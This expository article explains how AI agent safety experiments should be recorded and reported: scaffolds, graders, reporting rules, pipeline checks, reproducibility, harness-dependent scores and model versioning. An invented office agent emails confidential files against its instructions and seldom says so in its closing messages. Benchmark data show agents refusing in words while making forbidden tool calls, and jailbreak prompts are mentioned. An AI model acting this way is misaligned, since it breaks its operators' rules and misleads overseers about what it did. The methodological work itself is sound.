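# Reporting AI safety experiments: run records, model identity, and keeping pipeline checks apart from results

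## What an agent experiment produces and what its record must allow

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer adds code that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and calls it again after each result until the work ends. Companies now sell agents that write software, deal with customers and operate computers. AI safety researchers run experiments on agents to learn what they do when no person checks each step, such as whether they break their instructions or hide a mistake. Researchers usually report the result as one number, the share of attempts in which the agent succeeded or misbehaved.

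Such numbers are hard to compare. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose results differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The two teams had put different code around the model. One had used the benchmark's official code, but somebody had since retagged it, so it was hard to tell which version the team had run. After an afternoon with the reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which figure to cite. They thought both teams had done something reasonable, but neither had published enough for a reader to decide whether the numbers were comparable.

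### The parts of an experiment

In this invented example, a research group wants to know how often an office agent takes a forbidden action. The agent works in a simulated company with a mailbox and a shared drive, and it has tools for reading and sending email and for opening, editing and moving files. The group writes 100 tasks, each an ordinary request such as sending a supplier the current prices, answering a customer's question about a contract, or giving an auditor the figures for March. The agent's standing instructions forbid it to email any file from a folder marked confidential to an address outside the company. In every task, emailing such a file to an outside address would be the quickest way to finish.

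The mailbox and the drive are the environment. The *scaffold* is the code around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop. At each step, the scaffold sends the model its instructions and what has happened so far. The model returns text and often a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file". The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A *run*, also called a rollout or a trial, is one attempt by one agent at one task, from first instruction to final state.

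Even the starting instructions can be hard to reconstruct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the task, the scaffold and the company that provides the model may each contribute some of the text that the model sees. The agent's behaviour also depends on both the scaffold and the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two together. If the scaffold asked for confirmation before every outside email, the office agent might send fewer confidential files without any change in the model.

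A *harness* is the code that starts runs, calls the model, collects outputs and applies the grader. Here it would set up a fresh mailbox for each task, launch the agent and save what happened. (Anthropic also uses "agent harness" for the scaffold, which causes some confusion.) The *grader* is the program, person or second model that decides whether a run succeeded or showed the behaviour sought. A simple program could search the outbox for confidential files by name, but it would miss a file's contents pasted into a message. A second model with written criteria might catch that, but it might also judge the same run differently if it graded it twice. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want the grader's input, criteria and decision kept with the run.

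The *transcript* is the ordered record of one run's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The *log* is the stored file that contains transcripts, along with settings, versions, errors, usage and scores. A reader who looks only at what the agent wrote in a transcript can be misled. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the office agent could say it had sent the prices without saying which file it attached.

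The *reporting rule* comes last. It is the procedure that turns a set of runs into a published number, including what is counted and what is dropped. The term comes from *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), which describes an analyst choosing a batch of runs, then choosing which fields of each run to read, and then applying the rule. Two scores can differ because of any of these choices, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

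### Pipeline checks, development runs and reported runs

The harness, environment and grader rarely all work correctly at the first attempt, so there will be many runs before the ones that matter. A *pipeline check* is a run made to test the harness, environment or grader rather than the model. In the simplest kind, a fixed script takes the model's place. For example, a script might send a confidential file to an outside address in five runs, to test whether the grader flags all five. The log then records a positive score for the forbidden action in each flagged run, even though no model was involved.

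A *development run* uses the real model while the researchers are still adjusting prompts, settings or graders. For example, they might find that the agent cannot tell which folder is confidential and reword the instruction. These runs provide evidence about the model, but they should not count towards the results, because the researchers chose each change after seeing what the last one did. If they reworded tasks until the agent misbehaved and then reported its behaviour on those same tasks, the rate of misbehaviour would partly reflect how many rewordings they had tried. A *reported run* counts towards a published result and should come after the adjusting has stopped.

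All of these runs leave files in the same format, which may well be in the same directory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* therefore advises evaluators to tag each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or a final test run. This guidance was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, and the office experiment is both. However, the guidance also says that many of its practices carry over to agents, and tagging logs this way doesn't depend on the kind of test.

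### What "12% of runs" leaves open

Suppose the group publishes the sentence "the agent did so in 12% of runs". A reader cannot tell from it which model the agent used, which runs the percentage includes, or what "did so" means. Even the model's name would leave some doubt, because providers change the model behind a name and sometimes answer with a different model from the one requested.

The invented log holds 100 reported runs, one for each task. In 12 of them, the agent sent a confidential file outside the company. In 6 more, it tried to, but the mail tool rejected the attachment as too large. Another 10 runs stopped when the simulated mail server crashed, before the agent had tried to send anything. The remaining 72 finished without the agent sending a forbidden email or trying to. The agent mentioned the confidential file in its closing message in only 4 of the 12 runs where it sent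 one. The five scripted checks are in the same directory as the reported runs.

| Reporting rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden emails sent, all reported runs | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Forbidden emails sent, crashed runs dropped | 12 of 90 | 13% |
| Sent or attempted, all reported runs | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Sent or attempted, crashed runs dropped | 18 of 90 | 20% |
| Forbidden emails sent, grader reads only the closing message | 4 of 100 | 4% |
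| Forbidden emails sent, scripted checks left in by mistake | 17 of 105 | 16% |

The last row is an error, and the 4% is close to one. The other four are defensible. Someone worried about leaked files would count emails sent, but someone who wants to know what the model is disposed to do would probably count attempts, because the size limit on attachments doesn't depend on the model.

Real experiments show spreads of this size. Masters and colleagues reexamined the public records of GAP, a benchmark that labels both what an agent says and what it does with its tools. Of 4,855 responses whose text counted as safe, 1,002 contained a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent visibly refused the request while making the call. They also scored stored outputs from other benchmarks under alternative rules. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the choice of grader changed scores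 by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In MLE-Bench, 34.2% of archived entries to data-science competitions passed if passing meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% passed if it meant winning a gold medal.

How missing results are counted can also change a comparison between agents. Two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o attempted SWE-bench Verified. One submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other submitted nothing for 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and 13.3 points if they are excluded. Yet Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

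They picked benchmarks that already had at least two public scoring rules, so these gaps indicate how large the effect can get, not how large it usually is. On two simpler tests, where the model gives a single answer, changing the rule moved scores by a point or less. That fits the office example, because a long run with tools, crashes and half-finished actions gives an analyst many more decisions to make than a multiple-choice answer does.

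### Four things called reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean at least four different things, and the terminology has long been unstable. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions of "reproducibility" and related terms that found no agreed meaning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so a badge's meaning depends on whether it is dated before or after 15 May of that year. One common definition, regenerating the results from the original data and code, is ambiguous for agent experiments because it requires running the agent again if "data" means the tasks, but not if it means the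 transcripts.

The simplest job is repeating the same runs, where the original team starts the same tasks again and changes nothing. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls this repeatability. Agents do not return identical results. According to the International Network's guidance, outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice between words, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times each on one data-analysis task. They found that the analyses varied under identical settings and concluded that users should look at the distribution over several runs and never rely on one.

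If every run of the office agent had the same independent 12% chance of a forbidden email, a second batch of 100 runs would give between 6 and 18 such emails about 95% of the time, so a repeat that came out at 8% would not contradict the first result. One run per task also cannot show whether twelve tasks provoke the action every time or all hundred provoke it occasionally, but repeated runs of each task can. In the second case, ten runs of any single task would produce at least one forbidden email with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Which case holds matters to a company that plans to use the agent every day. To distinguish them, the record must include the result of each run, by task, with its settings, and not just an average.

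ACM now uses "reproducibility" to mean that another team re-runs the experiment with the original tasks, scaffold, environment, grader and settings. This requires the exact version of each, plus the exact model, and even a small gap can prevent it. For instance, software environments are usually shared as packaged images, and an image's label can later point to different contents. A digest avoids this problem because it is a fingerprint computed from the contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no digest in any of the eight agent-benchmark papers they scored. Their audit was small and had only one scorer, but checking whether a paper gives a digest takes little judgment.

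A result can be wrong even if re-running the code reproduces it. Desai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers claimed to identify suicidal thinking from brain scans with 91% accuracy, and shared their code and part of their data. Two other researchers read the analysis closely and found that information from the test data had leaked into the choice of the classifier's inputs, an error that re-running the same code would have repeated. The paper was later retracted.

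Re-scoring the stored runs under another rule does not require a model. Anyone with the invented log could work out every row of the table above in an afternoon, but the published 12% alone is not enough to work out any of the others. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call the original scores primary and whatever later analysts derive from the logs secondary. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,600 published simulations in which model-driven agents influence one another's opinions, and excluded 145 of them. Of these, 38 contained values other than the two permitted opinions, and in the other 107 the recorded opinion disagreed with the majority of the raw votes behind it. Itkin could detect the second fault only because the original team had published the raw votes.

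The record for re-scoring must hold whole transcripts, final states and any dropped runs. For agents, this is arguably the most valuable of the four records because it is so hard to replace. Masters and colleagues argue that models, tool interfaces and libraries change faster than a later group can rebuild the set-up, and that long runs on leading models cost too much to repeat. Re-scoring cannot repair a badly built task or show how the agent would behave today.

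The remaining job is to test the claim with a new experiment that uses other tasks, another scaffold or another grader. ACM calls this replicability when the second group develops everything independently. Itkin's paper contains a similar test, though by the same author. In earlier rounds, adding past opinions to a forecast had seemed to help for one model and hurt for another. Itkin then fixed the methods and main comparisons in advance and collected responses to 24 new statements. The contrast did not reappear for forecasts made from the starting state, which re-scoring the earlier runs could not have shown.

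Desai and colleagues rank the four kinds of evidence in roughly this way, though their scheme has no separate category for re-scoring, and they hold that a finding from a new experiment should generally outweigh one from a re-run. That seems right for a broad claim about how models behave, but less clearly right for a claim about one agent. If a second group wrote its own tasks and found forbidden emails in 3% of runs, it might have refuted the first group's 12%, or it might have written easier tasks, used a later model or not counted attempts. The second group needs only an exact statement of the claim to start: which model and scaffold, what counts as forbidden, under what conditions, and by what rule. It also needs the first group's log to explain the disagreement afterwards.

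## Sharing code and settings (2018 to 2024)

In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers commonly assumed that others could reproduce a team's result if the team released its code, hyperparameters and random seeds. Hyperparameters are settings a researcher picks before training, such as the size of the network. A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same series of random choices. The assumption suited experiments in which a team trained and measured its own small model. It suits experiments on language models less well, because another company has usually trained the model and much of the variation in results comes from how the model is measured.

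### Seeds and code in reinforcement learning

The assumption needed qualifying even for small models. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, published at a conference in 2018, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one such algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, with the same hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the group averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Had the groups been labelled as two different methods, the difference could have been published as an improvement. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a single split shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. Still, sample sizes were usually small enough to allow such gaps. *How Many Random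 Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

The choice of code also affected results. Three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters. Papers often left out the kind of detail that causes such differences. A high reward could also be misleading about behaviour. For example, a simulated swimmer could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing.

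Henderson and colleagues recommended running many seeds, testing for significance and showing the learned behaviour as well as the score. They also wanted researchers to report every hyperparameter, implementation detail and evaluation method, both for the new method and for the older ones it is compared with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still cites Henderson and colleagues when it recommends several seeds. It adds that reproducibility requires a traceable experiment, a measured variance and a conclusion that doesn't depend on one hidden seed, but not bit-for-bit identical output.

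### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to make such reporting routine in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme's three parts: a code policy, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. It cites an earlier attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the figures are also consistent with papers leaving out details that other researchers need to replicate the work.

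The checklist asked authors whether their paper included, among other things:

- source code, with all its dependencies
- the range of hyperparameters they had tried, and how they chose among them
- an explanation of any data they had excluded
- the exact number of evaluation runs
- a clear definition of the measure behind each result
- error bars, and a description of the computers they had used.

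Several of these items would help a reader of the office-agent experiment, particularly those on exclusions and the number of runs. However, the list has no item for prompt wording, and only a general one for how a program scores outputs.

Under the code policy, papers that tested a new algorithm were expected to provide code by the final deadline, but this was not enforced. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% at NeurIPS 2018 to 74.4% a year later. Reviewers reported seeing code 5,298 times, looking at it 2,255 times and finding it useful 1,315 times. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved.

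The policy also accepted a fresh implementation in place of the code that had produced the results, and it accepted code that could not run without private data or special hardware. These concessions were sensible, since a strict rule would have excluded much work on medical records, for example. But because of them, a paper could comply with the policy even if readers could not find out exactly what had produced its numbers.

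### One model, two scores

For language models, even the original code wasn't enough if a reader didn't know which code it was. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it in a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in its own paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three public programs for running MMLU. One came from the Berkeley team that wrote the questions, and another was HELM, from Stanford. The leaderboard used the third, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Each program tested the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

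| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

(Masters and colleagues attribute the 63.7 to the Berkeley code, as does one passage of Hugging Face's post, but the post's table lists 63.6 for that code.) Falcon-40B scored higher than both LLaMA models under lm-eval but lower than both under the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher under lm-eval than under the other two, so no fixed correction would convert one program's scores into another's.

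The programs differed first in the prompt. The Berkeley code began with a line naming the subject, such as US foreign policy, followed by the question and options A to D. HELM did the same but added "Question:" before the question. lm-eval left out the subject line and added both "Question:" and "Choices:". All three put five solved examples before each question, though the order may have differed.

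The Berkeley code and HELM also extracted the answer differently. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and chose the most probable letter, even if some other token was more probable. HELM had the model write its next token and compared it with the correct letter, so any other token counted as wrong.

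The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared whole options, each made up of the letter and the text after it. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In practice, the program added up logarithms:

log P(option) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

It could also divide the sum by the number of tokens, to reduce the effect of an option's length.

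The Berkeley code, HELM and lm-eval can score the same question differently even when the model's probabilities are the same. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.25 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.35 to an irrelevant word. The Berkeley code marks the model right because A has a higher probability than the other letters. HELM marks it wrong because the irrelevant word has the highest probability overall. Now suppose the probability that the model goes on to write the text of the option is 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". The whole options then have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.225, so lm-eval picks B (if it doesn't adjust for length) and marks the model wrong.

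Hugging Face did not measure the effect of each difference separately. But the Berkeley code and HELM agreed to within about a point on every LLaMA model, even though they extracted answers differently. This suggests that most of the LLaMA gap came from comparing whole options, and perhaps some of it from the missing subject line. Contributors later changed lm-eval to match the Berkeley code.

The gap arose even though all three programs were public, and fixing the random seed would not have closed it. The public code did let Hugging Face find the cause. Its post also lists the commits (identifiers for saved versions of a program) it used for HELM and lm-eval, so a reader can look up the version that gave 48.8%.

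### Shared harnesses, exact prompts and saved outputs

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws general lessons from the lm-eval maintainers' three years of problems like this one. They recommend that researchers share a harness instead of rewriting each benchmark, since every rewrite can introduce small differences. They also recommend publishing the exact prompts and evaluation code together because, they say, the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or tidied up for human readers.

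Stanford CRFM found that many model developers described their prompts in too little detail for anyone else to recreate them. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that an outside team measured 65.22% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while Google's own paper reported 71.8%. Both evaluations included five examples in the prompt.

A shared harness also changes over time, so its name alone does not identify the code that was run. In lm-eval, a configuration file can set a task's prompt and scoring, and a report can include that file and the library's version. *Score gap in arc challenge*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, shows why the version matters. (This ARC is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI-3 below.) A model by the developer wonhosong scored 58.3 on the leaderboard but 65.19 when wonhosong ran lm-eval at home. The leaderboard's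 staff explained that their earlier version had lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models because of how these models handle white space. They re-ran the model and got 62.0 on one of lm-eval's two accuracy measures and 64.9 on the other, which was the one wonhosong had used.

Biderman and colleagues also ask researchers to share the model's outputs, so that others can re-score them and run significance tests even after a provider withdraws the model. They advise against copying scores from other papers unless the same code produced them. They recommend reading a small batch of outputs before a full run, since bugs are common.

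Their advice on uncertainty distinguishes two kinds of variation. Running the same questions several times shows how much a model's answers vary. By default, lm-eval instead estimates how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind. An error bar can represent either, so readers need to know which one it shows.

A shared harness makes scores comparable, but they can all be wrong in the same way. Biderman and colleagues say that lm-eval aims at consistent measurement, whether or not a benchmark measures anything useful. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on the easier ARC questions in the cloze format and 26.5% in the format usual for MMLU, which is roughly what guessing would give. They admit that if the MMLU format had been the standard everywhere, they might have blamed their training data and used a lot of computing time on the wrong problem. They have also seen developers tune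 models to the leaderboard's format without making them more capable.

### The same problem in 2026

These recommendations are now routine advice, but people can still quote a score without naming the harness used to get it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

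The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model keeps between calls. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. This kind of memory is part of the scaffold, which ARC Prize includes in "harness". OpenAI had already drawn attention to these features in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of switching them on for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

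The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness's 62.7% came from maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter's 99.9% came from high effort, one of the lower settings. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scored 98.6%, so the harness accounts for a gap of 35.9 points. At high effort, the Standard harness scored 54.8%, a gap of 45.1 points. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

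ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Both seem worth knowing, and someone worried about what an agent could do in practice should probably look at the higher score.

Comparisons that mix the two conditions are misleading. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives both conditions. Other coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the custom adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch report did this. The gain is 92.1 points in the mixed comparison and 54.9 points, still very large, when both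 models use the Standard harness.

This gap is also harder to correct afterward than the one on MMLU, much of which probably came from how each program read the model's probabilities. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent played differently because it had different information, so rescoring the runs behind the 62.7% could not reproduce the runs behind the 99.9%.

A report of an agent experiment therefore has to name the harness and scaffold, with their commits, and state what the scaffold keeps between calls. It also has to give the exact prompt with any examples, the version of the task set, and the model's settings, including reasoning effort. It has to describe how answers are extracted and what the grader compares them with, and give the number of runs and the spread between them. If any of this differs between two models being compared, the difference should appear beside the scores. For Astra, a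 short version would be "62.7% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort, with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the model's own notes".

Which messages a scaffold keeps can also affect safety results. If the office agent's scaffold dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long, it might drop the rule against sending confidential files.

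## Models that change or cannot repeat an answer (2023 to 2025)

A research team can keep exact copies of its scaffold, prompts and grader, but it often cannot keep a copy of the model. Hugging Face could compare three programs on LLaMA-65B because it could load the model's weights into each one. Researchers who test GPT-4 or Claude do not have the weights. They send text to the provider's API, the interface through which programs use the model, and receive text back. The provider chooses which weights a model name refers to, which software and chips run them, and when to end the service. It may also run a different model from the one requested.

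### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. Many of GPT-4's results changed substantially.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that passes the tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
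| Same code, after removing any text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers the same questions after a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Answers opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Finds the exact answer as a Wikipedia-searching agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

A jailbreak prompt is written to get round a model's refusals, so a safety paper that reported the 78% would have badly misdescribed the June version. The agent's result depended on both the model and its scaffold. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not put it in the format the scaffold required, so the scaffold returned an error.

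Some answers would have changed even without an update. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed, which is too many to put down to chance. Anyone who suspects that a model has changed needs to compare the difference between versions with the difference between repeated runs of the same version.

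*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the paper's first version, argues that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. Models acquire their abilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly fine-tune models afterwards, which is cheaper and can bring out or suppress an ability. The code results fit this view. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail as returned. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks for the revised paper, the June version did better than the March one.

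The prime-number test is a harder case. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The commentary reported a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that both were equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the March version still scored 84.0%.

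The two teams chose different composites, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. The commentary's composites had no factor below 30, so their last digits did not show that they were composite. A model that answered "composite" only for numbers ending in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test. That doesn't prove the March version worked this way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, though the commentary points out that in one of the paper's examples the model listed the possible divisors but never did the divisions.

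The prompt asked the June version to think step by step, but it mostly gave no written reasoning. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, against 638.3 in March. Its 51.1% is therefore weak evidence of what it could have done with its working written out. In a safety experiment, though, a change in behaviour may matter as much as a lost ability. If an update made the office agent more willing to send confidential files, the old 12% would be wrong even if the agent's abilities had not changed.

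This much of the argument was possible only because OpenAI still offered both versions and Chen and colleagues had released their prompts and the models' responses.

### The withdrawal of Codex

Sometimes the old version isn't available at all. Codex was an OpenAI model that turned plain language into computer code, and researchers had been using it since 2021. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for the model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counts 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which is probably too low because it leaves out work published elsewhere or still in draft. OpenAI told users to move to GPT-3.5, which The Decoder said was probably better at coding. But if someone repeated an old paper's experiment on GPT-3.5 and got a different result, they could not tell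 whether the paper had been wrong or the models differed.

After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply for continued access to Codex, but only for a limited period and on terms that AI Snake Oil considered opaque. Anyone who had saved Codex's outputs could still re-score them. OpenAI launched a coding tool called Codex CLI in April 2025 and a coding agent called Codex a month later, according to a note it added to its original announcement, OpenAI (2021). A paper that says only "we used Codex" now needs a date so that readers can tell which Codex it used.

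OpenAI's notice periods are now longer. As of November 2026, it promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, it allows three months for snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and preview models may get only two weeks. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. A team that tests a new model and then spends a year on analysis and peer review may find that readers have only a few months to repeat the work.

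### Aliases, snapshots and fingerprints

An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a different model. For example, chat-latest gives programmers the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a study that called chat-latest from September to December would have mixed three versions under one name. OpenAI calls it a snapshot, which is confusing because the model behind the name changes.

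A *snapshot* usually means a dated version of a model with its own name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* policy (in a third-party copy) says that prompts may work differently from one snapshot to the next and recommends naming a fixed version in each call. This protects an experiment from a silent change of model until the provider shuts the snapshot down. It doesn't guarantee identical answers, and the software around the model can still change. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models received images. It kept the same model names and advised affected users to rerun their evaluations, since the bug could have affected the results of any screenshot tests run in those three days.

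A *backend fingerprint* is a code that the API returns with an answer to identify the configuration that produced it. OpenAI designed it for use with a random seed that the researcher sends with the request. OpenAI says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which documents the same feature, warns that a higher limit on output length generally makes answers less repeatable; this is a problem for agents because their runs are long.

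A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean a new model, either. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that three of four calls to gpt-3.5-turbo returned the same fingerprint and the fourth returned a different one. Fingerprints are still worth storing, since they are easy to store and may help to date a change, but they cannot show that the weights stayed the same.

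These controls may also be disappearing for agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still described the seed and fingerprint for Chat Completions, the company's older interface. But GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the newer Responses interface, and a developer who asked *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could not find a way to set a seed there. Astra also doesn't let users choose a temperature.

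### Why temperature zero does not repeat an answer

A model's answers vary even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in these totals can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

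Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model produces text, the software normally adds numbers in a fixed order, regardless of which of the graphics chip's cores finishes first. When the team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip, the results were identical to the last bit. Many engineers had thought the order changed because the cores work at once and whichever finishes first adds its number first.

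The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling. To save time, the server processes requests from several users in one batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up all of one request's numbers. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The same full set of requests would always produce the same answers, but a single customer cannot see or control what everyone else is sending, so an agent's answer can change with how busy the server is.

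To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

The remedy is to make the calculation *batch-invariant*, meaning the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to change is attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. The usual method divides a long sum into as many equal parts as it needs to use the chip fully, such as four parts of 250 for a sum over 1,000 items. The batch-invariant method fixes the size of the parts instead, dividing the same sum into three parts of 256 and one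 of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention program cut that to 42 seconds, still 61.5% longer than with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the method built into SGLang, another program for running models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so researchers can repeat an answer at temperatures above zero.

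This seems a reasonable trade-off for a team running an open-weight model on its own machines when it needs to reproduce a failure to find a bug. The method doesn't help with a closed model unless the provider adopts it, and a different chip or software version may still change the result. Exact repetition also does little to show how often an agent misbehaves, because a hundred identical answers from the office agent to the same task would give the group only one distinct observation.

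### Serving differences and faults

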